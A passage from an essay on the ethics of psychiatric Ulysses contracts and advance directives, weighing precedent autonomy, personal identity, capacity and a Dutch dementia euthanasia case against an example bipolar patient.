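Even there the fit is imperfect. The man at the bridge lacks information that he can be given within a minute, whereas P has known for years what happens to his flat when he is manic but cannot apply this to himself on Sunday. Telling him again will not help, so the "holding back" lasts for weeks and involves drugs he does not want, which can be very hard on him even if the justification is a soft one.

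Defenders of directives also need more than soft paternalism, because it doesn't make a directive binding. If doctors may, for the patient's good, override any refusal made without capacity, they could do this for someone who had never written a directive. The directive would then be only evidence of what is good for the patient, and a doctor who disagreed with it could set it aside. Under precedent autonomy, by contrast, if P has chosen four weeks in hospital and his doctor thinks eight would be better for him, the four-week limit should hold because P set it.

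Eight articles in the review call the override self-paternalism and argue that it is acceptable because the person directs the interference himself. Delaere dislikes the term because it suggests two people, one of whom manages the other. He thinks that if anyone is acting paternalistically, it is the psychiatrist. That seems the better description, because somebody else carries out P's instructions while P objects, and the label should not obscure that person's responsibility.

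### Telling a change of mind from a symptom

These arguments all assume that P has not really changed his mind. Standing and Lawlor illustrate the difference between a change of mind and a relapse with two versions of Jack, a man who has a Ulysses contract. In one, Jack makes an appointment with his psychiatrist to cancel the contract and explains that he no longer accepts the idea of treatment against his will. In the other, the police have arrested him, a friend says he has stopped taking his medication, and Jack insists that he is fine and doesn't need it anymore. They argue that people who have changed their minds tend to revise the contract in advance, while relapsing patients act on impulse and are unlikely to book an appointment.

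For less obvious cases, Standing and Lawlor adopt Spellecy's test, which draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention. Bratman distinguishes desires from plans, which have inertia in that people don't reopen them whenever they feel like doing something else. A strong wish to leave the hospital therefore doesn't prove that the patient has given up his plan to stay. The assessor should look for signs that he has rationally reconsidered the plan. False beliefs, poor reasoning, neglect of relevant considerations, and wishes that clash badly with his long-term plans are all evidence that he hasn't.

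Suppose P says that the drug left him unable to play music for months after his last admission, and that he would now rather risk losing his possessions than take it again. He is weighing a new reason against his original reasons for writing the directive. If he instead says that he has read all the books of the future and that the hospital envies him, he has not reconsidered his earlier decision.

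The test needs care when the directive is capacity-sensitive. Standing and Lawlor would let the contract prevail, even if the patient is still competent, unless there is enough evidence of a real change of mind. But Gergel and Owen hold that anyone with capacity may revoke a directive, which surely includes revoking it for a bad reason. Evidence that P has reconsidered his plan can help show that he has capacity, but if he has capacity anyway, he should not have to prove that he reconsidered well.

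It would also be unfair to give too much weight to a failure to cancel a directive, because people put off paperwork. And a person can stop treatment without changing her mind about the directive. Spellecy describes Lucy, a professor of microbiology with schizophrenia. After a long period without a relapse, she tends to decide she no longer needs her medication and stop taking it. Eventually she disappears and lives on the streets until the police pick her up. Her decision to stop may well be competent, made before any symptoms return. But if she had a self-binding directive, stopping her medication would not revoke it, because she has only changed her mind about whether she will relapse, and that doesn't show what she wants others to do if she does.

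Some changes begin as symptoms and then last. P's "bible-bashing" is one of his warning signs, but suppose he was still going to church every week a year after a manic episode ended. It would be insulting to go on calling his faith a symptom. Whether a new conviction survives recovery is probably the best evidence of whether it is real, but doctors have to act before they can have that evidence.

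### Permission or obligation

Hallich (2024) bases an argument on this kind of hindsight in *Ulysses revisited*. He distinguishes justifying an action from making it right, a difference he thinks philosophers overlook when they ask whether a Ulysses contract is binding or the patient's present wishes override it. The contract authorizes doctors to treat the patient by force and protects them from blame and sanctions for doing so, but whether the treatment was right depends on whether the patient agrees to it afterward. A doctor who follows the contract may therefore be justified and still turn out to have acted wrongly, while a doctor who ignores it may turn out to have acted rightly. Hallich concludes that these contracts are not morally binding and should not be legally binding, and that they differ in this respect from directives for conditions such as dementia.

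Hallich could accept all four premises of the numbered argument and still reject its conclusion. The premises may show that clinicians are allowed to follow P's directive without showing that they should.

The distinction is useful, but retrospective consent is an awkward standard because, on the night, a doctor can only predict what P will say later. In his case the prediction is fairly easy, because he has complained for years that compulsory treatment came too late. His later agreement may not be entirely free, either, since a patient who has just recovered might think it prudent to agree with a psychiatrist who can detain him again.

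P also gains very little if the directive only permits his clinicians to act early. It protects them from blame if they do, but they remain free to wait, which is what he complains of now. He seems to need something closer to Gergel and Owen's rule, under which staff follow the agreed treatment unless new clinical information justifies a change. This allows a doctor to set the directive aside when following it would be a mistake, but requires the doctor to give a reason.

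## Whether the earlier person may speak for the later one

P's directive assumes that the man with strangers in his flat on Sunday is the same person who signed it in the spring. P and his family say he is a different person when he is manic. People usually mean this loosely, but some philosophers have asked whether it could be literally true after a severe enough change. If it were true of P, his clinicians would be detaining one person on another's instructions.

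The directive could fail even if P is the same man throughout. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. His first order no longer counts, although he is the same general. So showing that P is one person doesn't show that what he wanted in the spring has authority on Sunday.

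### The young Russian

Parfit holds that a person's survival over time consists in physical and psychological continuity, with no deeper fact behind it. Psychological continuity is made up of connections such as memories, intentions and character traits, which usually weaken over decades. When they have weakened greatly, Parfit finds it natural to speak of an earlier and a later self, much as a historian might divide Russia's history into the Empire and the Soviet Union.

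His best-known example concerns a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his "corrupted later self".

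In middle age he does ask. Parfit supposes that he is thinking clearly, and that his wife accepts the ordinary rule that whoever received a promise can waive it. She may still believe she is bound, because as she sees it, only the young man she loved and married could have released her, and he is gone. Her position is like that of someone who promised a friend, now dead, to help his children.

Parfit contrasts this with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes and later begs for one. The smoker cannot release his friend just by begging, because addiction clouds his judgment. Parfit treats Odysseus at the mast as a similar case. Neither case requires successive selves to explain it. P on Sunday is like Odysseus, so a defender of P's directive need not address the Russian's case.

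In Parfit's example, a young Russian signs away land he will inherit in middle age and has his wife promise not to let him revoke the gift, even if he later asks her to. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, points out that Parfit relies on the principle that only the self who received a promise can waive it, but violates the related principle that no self can bind another by its own promise. If the middle-aged man who inherits the land is a different self, the young man had no right to sign it away.

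Beck playfully argues that the wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so she may no longer be bound by her promise. And if losing one's ideals is like dying, she is now the young man's widow, not the wife whose consent the document requires. His more serious point is that the husband has kept many of his memories, traits and projects. She made her promise to all of him, not only to the socialist in him, so he keeps some right to release her from it.

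One could answer that the young man is disposing of property before anyone has it, much as people do in a will. That might justify giving the land to the peasants, but it wouldn't help P, who is signing away several weeks of liberty, because nobody can give away another person's liberty. If the manic man were a different self from P, that would explain why he couldn't cancel the directive, but it would also mean that P had no right to write it.

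### The "someone else" objection

Critics of advance directives have turned the same thought into a general objection. People may give instructions about themselves but not about others. If a person survives only while enough psychological continuity remains, a severe illness may destroy so much of it that the patient is a new individual. The person who wrote the directive would then have no more authority over that patient than over anyone else. According to *Descendants and Advance Directives*, the objection was first formulated by Rebecca Dresser, the legal scholar who analyzed voluntary commitment contracts in 1982. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and David DeGrazia called it "the slavery argument" and "the someone-else problem", respectively.

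The objection depends on how much a person can change and still be the same person. Buchanan (1988) argues in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem* that patients rarely change more than that. If a moderate loss of memory or an altered character were enough to end a person's existence, then debts, contracts, promises and criminal responsibility would lapse all the time, because they assume that people survive large changes. If only a devastating loss is enough, few patients have suffered one, and those who have may no longer be persons at all. Buchanan takes this view of permanent unconsciousness and neurological dementia. He concludes that nobody has to choose between the former person's wishes and a new person's life in these cases, because there is no new person.

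This still leaves someone to care for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, Buchanan and the philosopher Dan Brock later argued that people have something like a property right over a successor who is no longer a person, comparable to their right to decide what happens to their corpse. The comparison is hard to accept when the patient enjoys gardening or music, because a corpse doesn't mind what happens to it.

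The objection is much weaker for mania. If the man in the flat were someone else, he would be trespassing in P's home and giving away P's furniture. He would also cease to exist when the episode ended, so an effective drug would kill him. Even people who oppose all forced treatment don't oppose it for that reason. The seventeen Dutch psychiatrists interviewed about psychotic patients tended to say that the patient was the same person in a different state.

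Michael Quante gives a more careful version of this answer in *Precedent autonomy and personal identity* (1999). He distinguishes persistence, which is whether the same individual still exists, from biographical identity, which is roughly who that individual takes himself to be. Mania may badly disrupt P's biographical identity, but he persists. Quante argues that blanket objections to advance directives and Ulysses contracts rest on confusing the two, and he accepts such directives and contracts as ways of prolonging autonomy in dementia and mental illness.

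Jennifer Radden, a philosopher of psychiatry, is more receptive to the language of successive selves, notably in her book *Divided Minds and Successive Selves* (1996). That language can describe what a family sees during a manic episode without implying that one person has replaced another. But it counts more strongly against self-binding as one gives it more moral weight, for the reason Beck gives.

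It seems safe to say that P is still the same person on Sunday, but this shows only that the directive and the refusal are both his. Deciding which should prevail is harder in dementia, because the later condition is permanent and the person who wrote the directive never recovers enough to explain it.

### Margo

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met a woman named Margo who had Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read a mystery novel in no apparent order, and seemed unable to remember people's names. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, while competent, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. In the imagined case, she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

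Dworkin would follow the directive. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* recounts his view that ignoring it would compromise the patient's autonomy and dignity, and would be crueler than following it.

Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests from critical interests. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as the enjoyment of a game. They end when the person can no longer have the experience, so giving a grown woman the dolls she wanted at six would do nothing for her. Critical interests concern whether what a person values comes about, even if she never experiences it. If a sailor wants his wooden boat preserved, people can still look after it for his sake after he dies. In the same way, Dworkin thinks, doctors can spare Margo a life that she considered degrading, even though she no longer understands why she thought so.

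This works only if Margo is still the woman who signed. Dworkin, in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, accordingly treats the interests of the competent and the demented stages as competing interests of one person. He gives the earlier interests priority because she has lost her capacity for autonomy, which he defines as the ability to act from "genuine preference or character or conviction or a sense of self". Losing the capacity to make one complicated medical decision would not be enough, since a person may still run her life in other respects. His threshold therefore requires a much greater loss of capacity than the one in P's directive.

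Dresser objected early on that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future. It is regrettable if Margo's earlier interest in avoiding dementia went unmet, but letting her die of pneumonia cannot repair that. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser argues that directives to hasten death should sometimes be disregarded while patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

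Dworkin's example of the sailor is a better answer to the first point than to the second. It shows that it makes sense to serve an interest whose owner has stopped thinking about it. But looking after the boat takes nothing from the dead sailor, whereas withholding antibiotics would deprive Margo of her painting and her novel. Her old interest still exists, but that doesn't show that it outweighs these. Critics of the cheerful picture of Margo point out that the early stages of her dementia may well have brought confusion and fear, but letting her die now would not spare her any of that.

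Directives can also become outdated. Buchanan and Brock (1990), in *Advance directives, personhood, and personal identity*, deny that a directive has the same moral standing as a choice a competent patient makes at the time of treatment, partly because treatments and the outlook for a disease may change after someone signs.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska disputes Dworkin's premise that patients like Margo can no longer form critical interests. The capacity for autonomy, as Dworkin describes it, combines the ability to value something with the ability to act on that value in a complicated world, and many brain disorders impair one without the other. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still care about her daughter but be unable to plan a visit to her, because she forgets within minutes what she was doing. Suppose she once prized her independence above everything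 and refused in advance to have her life prolonged. She has since lost that commitment, but her attachment to her family gives her a strong reason to live. Jaworska thinks that attachment should govern her care, and that whoever decides for her should help her act on it.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin requires even less. She thinks anyone who can exercise a will, and so control some of what happens to her, has a claim to have that will protected. A defender of Dworkin can reply that a preference for tea over coffee matters less than a conviction about how one's life should end. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Jaworska's argument, because the patient she describes has convictions.

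Jaworska's argument seems to count against enforcing P's contract, because he cares intensely about his scientific discoveries when manic. But Franklin-Hall's test, which depends on the values a person still holds at t2, distinguishes his case fairly well from that of the woman with Alzheimer's. P's old values have come back after every mania, whereas she has lost her commitment to independence for good, so her directive expresses a value she no longer holds.

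Dworkin would say that the value remains hers because she never autonomously gave it up. The dispute is then about whether a value can belong to somebody who will never hold it again. The philosopher Jeff McMahan accepts that the patient is the same individual but argues that one's concern for one's own past or future should weaken as the psychological ties weaken. He nonetheless sides with the earlier person when the patient is no longer a person, partly because the earlier self lived the longer and more unified part of the life. Jaworska, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, replies that a few years of senility can do only limited damage to the story of a successful life, while the patient has everything at stake. When the two conflict, a contented woman's survival seems to matter more than the coherence of her life story.

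### A death in a Dutch nursing home

In April 2016 a doctor in the Netherlands ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease, based on her written directive. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025), Dutch law requires a voluntary and well-considered request from a well-informed patient. The suffering must be unbearable, with no prospect of improvement and no reasonable alternative. An independent physician must agree beforehand, and a regional committee reviews every case afterward. The euthanasia statute also accepts a written request in place of a spoken one when the patient can no longer express her will.

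The woman had written her directive in 2012, after her diagnosis. She asked for euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still mentally competent to some degree. She did not want to go into an institution for people with dementia. In 2015 she revised the directive to ask for euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. This made it very hard to apply, because she would probably no longer be able to make that judgment when it was needed.

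In the nursing home she was often agitated and distressed. She frequently said she wanted to die, but at other times she said it was too soon, or that things weren't bad enough. The doctor concluded that she no longer understood what euthanasia meant and did not discuss the plan with her. On the day of the euthanasia, the doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and later injected more. As the doctor injected the lethal drugs, the woman moved to get up. Her relatives held her while the doctor finished.

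The regional committee found that the doctor had not met the legal requirements. It considered the directive unclear and criticized how the doctor had carried out the euthanasia. Prosecutors brought charges, but a court in The Hague cleared the doctor in 2019. The case then went to the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that a doctor may carry out a written request for euthanasia from a patient with advanced dementia if all the statutory conditions are met. The request must cover the situation in which the patient can no longer express her will. If the wording is unclear, the doctor may interpret it using other evidence of what she meant. The doctor does not have to ask an incapable patient to confirm the request, but must consider whether anything she says or does indicates that her situation is not the one she had in mind. The court also allowed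 doctors to sedate a patient beforehand to prevent agitation.

This gives an earlier decision considerable authority, though less than Dworkin wanted. The patient must be suffering unbearably when euthanasia is performed, so a Dutch doctor could not lawfully have given a cheerful Margo a lethal injection, whatever she had signed. (She could have refused antibiotics in advance, since Gloeckler and colleagues report that Dutch law makes such refusals binding.) In the 2016 case, the woman's misery at the time and her earlier wishes arguably both supported euthanasia, which makes the outcome easier to defend than the way it was carried out.

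The words "not yet" are the most troubling part. If she no longer understood the question at all, they could not cancel her request. But her revised directive had asked people to wait until she thought the time was right, and "not yet" was at least an attempt to say whether it was. The court's approach lets a doctor treat the words as a symptom if the other evidence supports it. A psychiatrist makes a similar judgment about P on Sunday, but P will be able to tell the psychiatrist later if it was wrong.

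### What endorsement afterward can justify

P's manias end after a few months, and his clinicians can then ask him whether they were right to detain him. The Dutch woman could never have judged her doctor's decision in this way. If her doctor had waited another year, she would only have been less able to answer.

In the 1970s the psychiatrist Alan Stone defended involuntary treatment with what he called the "thank you" theory. It holds that compulsion respects a patient if he will be grateful for it once he recovers. Researchers have since asked many patients how they look back on coercion, but their answers are hard to interpret because the treatment may have produced the gratitude.

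If a drug made people approve of whatever their doctors had done to them, their approval would be no evidence that the treatment was right. Real treatment does not do this, but a man who has spent six weeks in a locked ward may still endorse his treatment for reasons other than its merits. He may think it prudent to tell his psychiatrist that it was necessary, or he may come to believe so because that makes the experience easier to live with.

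Some endorsements should count even though treatment helped to cause them. A diabetic whose blood sugar has fallen dangerously low may become confused and push away a glass of juice. His wife gets him to drink it anyway, and ten minutes later he thanks her. The sugar caused his thanks by restoring his judgment, and he would have said the same thing before his blood sugar fell. We should judge an endorsement by whether treatment restored a view the person already held or gave him a new one.

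P's clinicians can check to some extent whether his approval is an effect of the treatment. For three years, when well, he has asked for early compulsion, so his approval in September would match an opinion he formed before this treatment. Some manias also pass without treatment, and what people say afterwards cannot be an effect of the drugs. A patient detained in a first episode has no earlier opinion about compulsion to compare it with, so her approval gives her doctors weaker evidence.

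High approval is not reassuring by itself. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients whose doctors overrode their refusals, suppose the override served what 70 of them cared about and failed the other 30. Of the 70, 63 later say they approve. If gratitude or pressure leads 24 of the other 30 to approve as well, 87 patients approve, but the override served only 72% of them, barely more than the 70% one would have assumed without asking. If only 6 of the 30 approve, total approval falls to 69, but the override served 91% of those who approve. Approval is more informative in the second case because patients who had reason to complain felt able to.

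That is a good reason for someone outside the treating team to ask P some months after discharge, when nobody is deciding whether to let him go home.

Even a completely free endorsement is biased, because P in September is much like P in the spring and so is likely to agree. The woman who called her manic self the child in her might approve of an override whenever she is well and condemn it whenever she is manic. Her approval when well would show that her refusal did not last, but not that it had no weight while it lasted. Giving priority to her view when well still requires an argument about capacity or about the values she keeps in both states, and the endorsement can only support that argument.

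It is more useful in practice, because P can act on what he thinks in September by revising or cancelling his directive before the next mania. The Dutch woman revised hers in 2015, but by the following spring she could no longer explain what she had meant by "the right time".

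## Overriding a refusal made with capacity

P wants his clinicians to admit him as early as the warm week in May, when he may still have capacity. Only a capacity-insensitive directive would allow that.

The argument from precedent autonomy doesn't justify overriding a refusal made with capacity, because that refusal has the same standing as the person's earlier directive. As the philosopher Zak Kopeikin notes, even Dworkin held that a person's present autonomy overrides her precedent autonomy while she is competent. Kopeikin also reports Radden's view that binding oneself and changing one's mind are both central expressions of autonomy. Defenders of overriding such a refusal therefore need a different argument, one that would not also allow people to sell themselves into slavery.

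### Mill's slavery contract

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the state should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. We normally leave people's bargains alone out of respect for their liberty. But a man who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty, so respect for liberty is no reason to hold him to the sale.

Some writers conclude that self-binding directives are void for the same reason. Stephenson and colleagues think the objection applies only to capacity-insensitive directives, presumably because someone who has lost capacity has already temporarily lost much of what Mill wanted to protect.

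Mill's argument doesn't obviously apply even to that kind of directive. If P signs away four weeks, he gives up one choice for that time and then gets it back, along with the power to cancel the directive. Standing and Lawlor answer Mill this way. P may even be freer over the whole year if an early admission lasts four weeks and a late one lasts three months.

But a short limit is not enough if P can never cancel. Standing and Lawlor would let a patient revoke the contract unless he is incompetent or "spiralling", their word for the stage when symptoms suggest a coming relapse. If P's clinicians count his wish to cancel as one of those symptoms, one four-week admission could follow another indefinitely. To avoid Mill's objection, the contract needs some period, perhaps the month after each discharge, in which a revocation made with capacity takes effect even if someone thinks he is spiralling.

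A proposal from transplant medicine comes closer to what Mill feared. Some writers want people who receive animal organs to consent irrevocably to infection control, and call this a Ulysses contract. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* rejects the label because these patients do not expect their judgment to become impaired. They may also have to accept lifelong monitoring, mainly to protect other people. There may be good public health reasons to require this, but they are different from the reasons for self-binding.

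Beyond rejecting slavery contracts, Mill doubted that any contract except one about money should leave a person with no freedom at all to withdraw. According to *Binding Future Selves* (2014), courts make a roughly similar distinction. They routinely hold people to bargains they regret, but have sometimes questioned doing so on matters of great personal significance. So the slavery argument doesn't apply to P's contract, but there is still a weaker presumption that he should be able to change his mind.

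### Promises to oneself

Suppose P skips the paperwork and simply promises himself in the spring that he will accept treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* explains why this might not bind him at all. If I owe you $5, you can waive the debt. If I owe myself $5, I can waive it whenever I like, so it is hard to see what I owe. The philosopher Marcus Singer put the puzzle in three premises in 1959:

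1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, B can give it up and release A.
3. Nobody can release himself from a duty.

If A and B are the same person, the first two premises imply that A can release himself from his duty, which contradicts the third. Singer concluded that there are no duties to oneself. Hobbes had made the same point about a sovereign, who can repeal any law that troubles him: "he that is bound to himself only is not bound."

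The most popular reply, which comes from Kant, is that we have duties to ourselves but cannot waive them, because they rest on lasting facts about us, such as our capacity for free choice, and not on agreements. That may explain why P should look after himself. But P created his arrangement for early admission, and people can usually release each other from duties they create by agreement.

The philosopher Paul Schofield suggests that we owe it to ourselves not to harm our future selves. On this view, P in May might owe it to P in September not to wreck the flat, and P in September is not yet there to release him from that duty. But Schofield also thinks we owe it to ourselves not to hamstring our future choices, which seems to count against signing the directive. And even if P owes himself a duty, that doesn't entitle a psychiatrist to enforce it.

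### What a second party adds

In practice, the drinker who has given his friend the car keys can no longer free himself just by changing his mind. But she made her promise to him, so he can still release her from it. Schelling asked whether we must, or even may, keep a promise after the person we made it to releases us, if we had promised to keep it despite his release.

In his directive, P consents to force that would otherwise be an assault, and his clinicians promise to use it. In May he withdraws the consent and excuses them from the promise. The clinicians more plausibly hold the authorization for his sake, somewhat like trustees, than as a right of their own. If the right were theirs, only they could waive it, just as only a lender can cancel a debt, but they would then own a claim on P's body, which is what makes the slavery contract objectionable. If they hold the authorization for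 his sake, their reason for ignoring his release must come from P.

Franklin-Hall gives one such reason by requiring that the earlier decision better express the values P still holds in May. The second party can hold P to his word, but whether that is justified still depends on how P's two decisions compare.

Schelling observes that when a drunk friend demands his keys, we usually feel obliged to the sober man who earlier asked for our help, because he is the one we will have to face tomorrow. He also admits to a bias. He writes about getting out of bed only when he is awake, so the self that would rather stay there "goes unrepresented". People who defend Ulysses contracts presumably also write at t1, so they may share this bias.

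### Plans, weakness of will and the longer view

In *Reviving Ulysses Contracts*, Spellecy responds to the charge that enforcing a contract against a legally competent patient is strong paternalism. He argues that a patient has genuinely changed his mind only if he has rationally reconsidered his plan. A patient who refuses treatment because he is enjoying himself, without rethinking the contract, shows weakness of will, because he is failing to do what he still plans to do. Holding him to his plan protects his own project, so Spellecy thinks enforcing some of these contracts can count as weak paternalism.

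The last step is doubtful. People with full capacity are often weak-willed. A man who meant to go running and stays in bed has not reconsidered his plan, but his neighbor may not drag him outside. If he had asked her to, she would have some excuse. So the plan shows which decision is the settled one, but most of the justification for forcing him comes from his request, which he is now trying to withdraw.

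The legal scholar Aditi Bagchi, in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, questions whether the settled decision deserves such respect. People continually revise their plans and values, so a binding commitment serves their old values and plans at the expense of their new ones. She thinks fickleness is a valuable moral feature of persons, though it conflicts with other moral interests. Her objection is strong against a commitment that lasts for decades, but weaker for P, who has returned to his old values after every mania. However, the clinicians in May don't yet know whether this is a mania.

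In 2008 the philosopher John Davis defended enforcing these contracts even when the patient is competent at the time he refuses, without giving the patient's earlier wishes any special authority. He had in mind patients who insult coworkers, make passes at neighbors or squander money during an episode and later regret it. Davis argued, roughly, that respecting a person's autonomy means letting him shape his circumstances as he wishes. On his view, because a patient will live for a long time with the consequences of what his clinicians do now, they should consider both what he wants today and what lets him shape his life over that whole period, which he can do through a directive.

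This explains why it matters that P will be living with the damage in September. But a man who marries rashly will also live with the consequences for years, and it would still be wrong for his friends to lock him up to stop the wedding. Davis can reply that the bridegroom never asked them to. That is true, but such a request would matter only because he made it earlier, so earlier wishes seem to have some authority after all. The argument also depends on predicting that P's new outlook won't last. If it will, respecting his autonomy over time means leaving him alone.

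### Ulysses passes the capacity test

Standing and Lawlor defend the override only for people who have relapsed before and are now spiralling, many of whom would pass a capacity test. They offer several arguments, including an appeal to soft paternalism, and want readers to consider them together.

One argument is that competence comes in degrees. A guitarist becomes more competent with practice, and a threshold of competence must be a point on some scale. P may be above the threshold in both April and May but further above it in April. His clinicians could therefore give the April decision more weight, or set the threshold higher for people who have signed a contract.

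Having reasoned better at an earlier time does not by itself justify enforcing the earlier decision. Most people reason better in the morning than at midnight, but nobody thinks that their morning decisions may be enforced against them at night. Raising the threshold for capacity is more promising if P himself chose the higher standard, since his clinicians would not then be raising it merely because they dislike his refusal. But in May he can reject that standard too, and he still has the capacity to do so.

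Standing and Lawlor also deny that a doctor who ignores the contract merely allows a harm. They accept that doing harm is generally worse than allowing it, but they point to exceptions. A father who lets his baby starve, for example, is no better than one who smothers her. A doctor has a duty of care to a vulnerable patient who has asked for help, so withholding that help may be neglect.

However, the baby has not refused to eat. When a competent adult refuses treatment, the doctor's duty to give it normally ends, so the question is whether the contract preserves that duty. Standing and Lawlor concede that this argument alone does not settle the question, and they hope to settle it by comparing the harms on each side.

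Standing and Lawlor's best argument is a new version of the myth. Ulysses sails alone on autopilot, tied to the mast, and only a controller on shore can release him. He hears the Sirens and radios to be released. He knows that everyone who tried to reach them has died on the rocks, but says this proves only that the attempt is very risky. At worst, he says, he will die happy, trying to do something extraordinary. He can understand, remember, reason and communicate, so he might well pass the test for capacity. They think it would be extreme to say the controller must let him go.

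That seems right. Schelling describes an even starker case from an early film of *Moby Dick*, in which three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith cauterizes the stump of his leg. Ahab knows what is about to happen and begs them not to do it. He had not asked anyone to hold him, but Schelling thinks nobody doubts the sailors did what they had to.

So a lucid refusal is not always decisive. But both men face grave danger and would need only brief restraint, with an obvious end point. The Sirens' song also affects everyone the same way, whereas P in May may only be enjoying the weather.

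### Dresser on prediction and force

Two of the objections in Stephenson and colleagues' review come from Dresser's articles of 1981 and 1984. She doubted that anyone could accurately predict how a crisis will escalate, and argued that clinicians would therefore admit some people unnecessarily. She also pointed out that physically enforcing a contract means calling on state power, which increases the coercion. According to Lundahl and colleagues, she was also among those who found it legally dubious to treat an earlier consent as absolutely binding on a patient who now resists.

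The invented man with six warning signs shows how much the first point matters. If two signs are enough to trigger detention, seven of his detentions fall in harmless spells, and he may never find out which seven. When he goes into hospital early and no mania follows, the treatment could have worked or there could have been nothing to treat, and he might thank his clinicians either way. A team that waits until he loses capacity at least learns which spells were harmless.

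The point about state power is a reason to distinguish contracts by what they authorize. A friend can keep a drinker's car keys overnight by herself, and if she is wrong, the drinker loses only a taxi fare. Enforcing P's contract requires a locked ward and possibly the police. The people who enforce it also have their own interests. Schelling admits that he likes other people to act civilized and get their work done, and a hospital or family may similarly find it convenient to hold a talkative man to his directive.

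### Borderline personality disorder

Lundahl and colleagues consider people with borderline personality disorder, whose capacity is usually intact. These patients have rapidly changing emotions and strong impulses to harm themselves, but they generally understand their condition and can reason about treatment. In Stockholm, some come to an emergency unit and agree to stay only if the doctor detains them, because they fear they won't be able to resist a suicidal impulse later. Doctors sometimes comply, although this has no basis in the Swedish Mental Health Act.

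Lundahl and colleagues reject the arguments for overriding a refusal made with capacity. They argue that if neurobiology removes these patients' free will, it removes everyone else's too. Even if the detention is called self-paternalism, a caregiver would still be overriding a person who is probably competent. The doctor also cannot assume that the desire for protection is authentic and the desire to leave is not. Lundahl and colleagues suspect that people call the destructive desire inauthentic because they dislike its consequences.

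The remaining practical argument is that a suicidal patient is safer behind a locked door than in the street. Lundahl and colleagues reply that several clinical guidelines advise against long stays for this group, and that taking over a patient's decisions may weaken her ability to get through the next crisis. They also cite data linking emergency visits and earlier admissions to later suicide. These data are weak evidence of harm, since the people in most danger probably visit most often. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether detention until the next day has these effects.

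A good trial could settle the dispute about benefit, but it would not satisfy critics who require both that the patient lacks capacity and that detention will help her. Even if the trial proved that one night on the ward saves lives, they would still object to detaining a patient who can decide for herself. Under this very demanding standard, it seems that the person she authorized to detain her would have to let her leave if she still had capacity.

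Their patients also differ from P in when they decide. P writes his directive between episodes, when he is well. The patient at the emergency desk asks for detention during a crisis, perhaps only hours before she will want to leave. She may be no more competent when she asks than when she objects, so most of the reasons for preferring the earlier decision do not apply.

### Addiction

Chrisoula Andreou's *Making a Clean Break* (2008) argues that Ulysses contracts have an important place in coping with addiction when the behavior comes from certain problematic preference structures. For example, a smoker might prefer every day to smoke today and quit tomorrow. His second choice is to quit today, and his last is never to quit. If he follows his first choice every day, he never quits.

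The smoker's preferences are the same at t1 and t2. Even while he begs for a cigarette, he ranks a lifetime of smoking last, so a friend who refuses him is protecting something he wants at that moment. His contract therefore meets Franklin-Hall's condition more clearly than a contract for a man in early mania, who may deny that there is anything to prevent. Bagchi's objection does not apply to the smoker's contract either, because he has no updated values for it to suppress.

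Other addicts have decided that the drug is worth what they lose by taking it. They are no longer putting off a plan to quit, so holding them to an old contract would be much harder to defend. Schelling adds that some attempts to stop smoking are so likely to fail that abandoning the attempt is better than continuing it.

It is also hard to say when the restraint should end. Odysseus sails out of earshot and P's mania passes, but a craving can return for years. If the contract lasts four weeks, the drinker may leave with the same craving he came in with. If it lasts until the craving has gone for good, it may never end, and Mill's argument applies to it after all. Contracts that keep someone away from a drink or a dealer for one bad night avoid this problem but achieve less.

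### Delay and shared control

A cooling-off period could come at the start, with P's directive taking effect only if he confirms it two weeks after signing. This would guard against haste and some kinds of pressure, and it would rule out contracts made at the emergency desk. But it would not help someone who changes his mind later.

Another possibility is to let the clinicians detain P in May but require them to release him three days after he revokes the directive with capacity. In the invented example, the seven harmless spells would then lead to 21 days of detention in total, instead of 196 under a fixed four-week term. This answers Mill's objection, because P can always get out, and if he has changed his mind he loses only three days. The delay also gives time for a real mania to become apparent. It doesn't satisfy Dresser or Lundahl and colleagues, because the clinicians still use force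 against someone who can decide for himself. If P's mania builds slowly, he may also keep his capacity until the fourth day and go home just before the damage begins.

P could also give somebody else a say. Bielby (2014), in *Ulysses arrangements in psychiatric treatment*, argues for taking capacity-insensitive arrangements seriously and proposes that patients share legal capacity with a trusted other, who helps them make the arrangement and carry it out. For example, if P needed his daughter's agreement to revoke the arrangement, she could accept a sensible change of mind at once. This helps with the problem of prediction, since she knows him better than a duty psychiatrist does. But if she always refuses, P is in the same position as Parfit's Russian, whose wife had promised never to consent.

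The delay could instead apply only to cancelling the directive, not to refusing treatment. If P has capacity when he turns down the tablets on Thursday, nobody makes him take them. If he also tears up the directive while his warning signs are present, the cancellation takes effect a week later. When he has no signs, he can cancel at once with a phone call. Under this rule no one uses force on a person who has capacity, which meets most of Dresser's objection about liberty and the main objection of Lundahl and colleagues. But if someone sincerely cancels and then loses capacity within the week, clinicians may treat him under a directive he no longer wanted.

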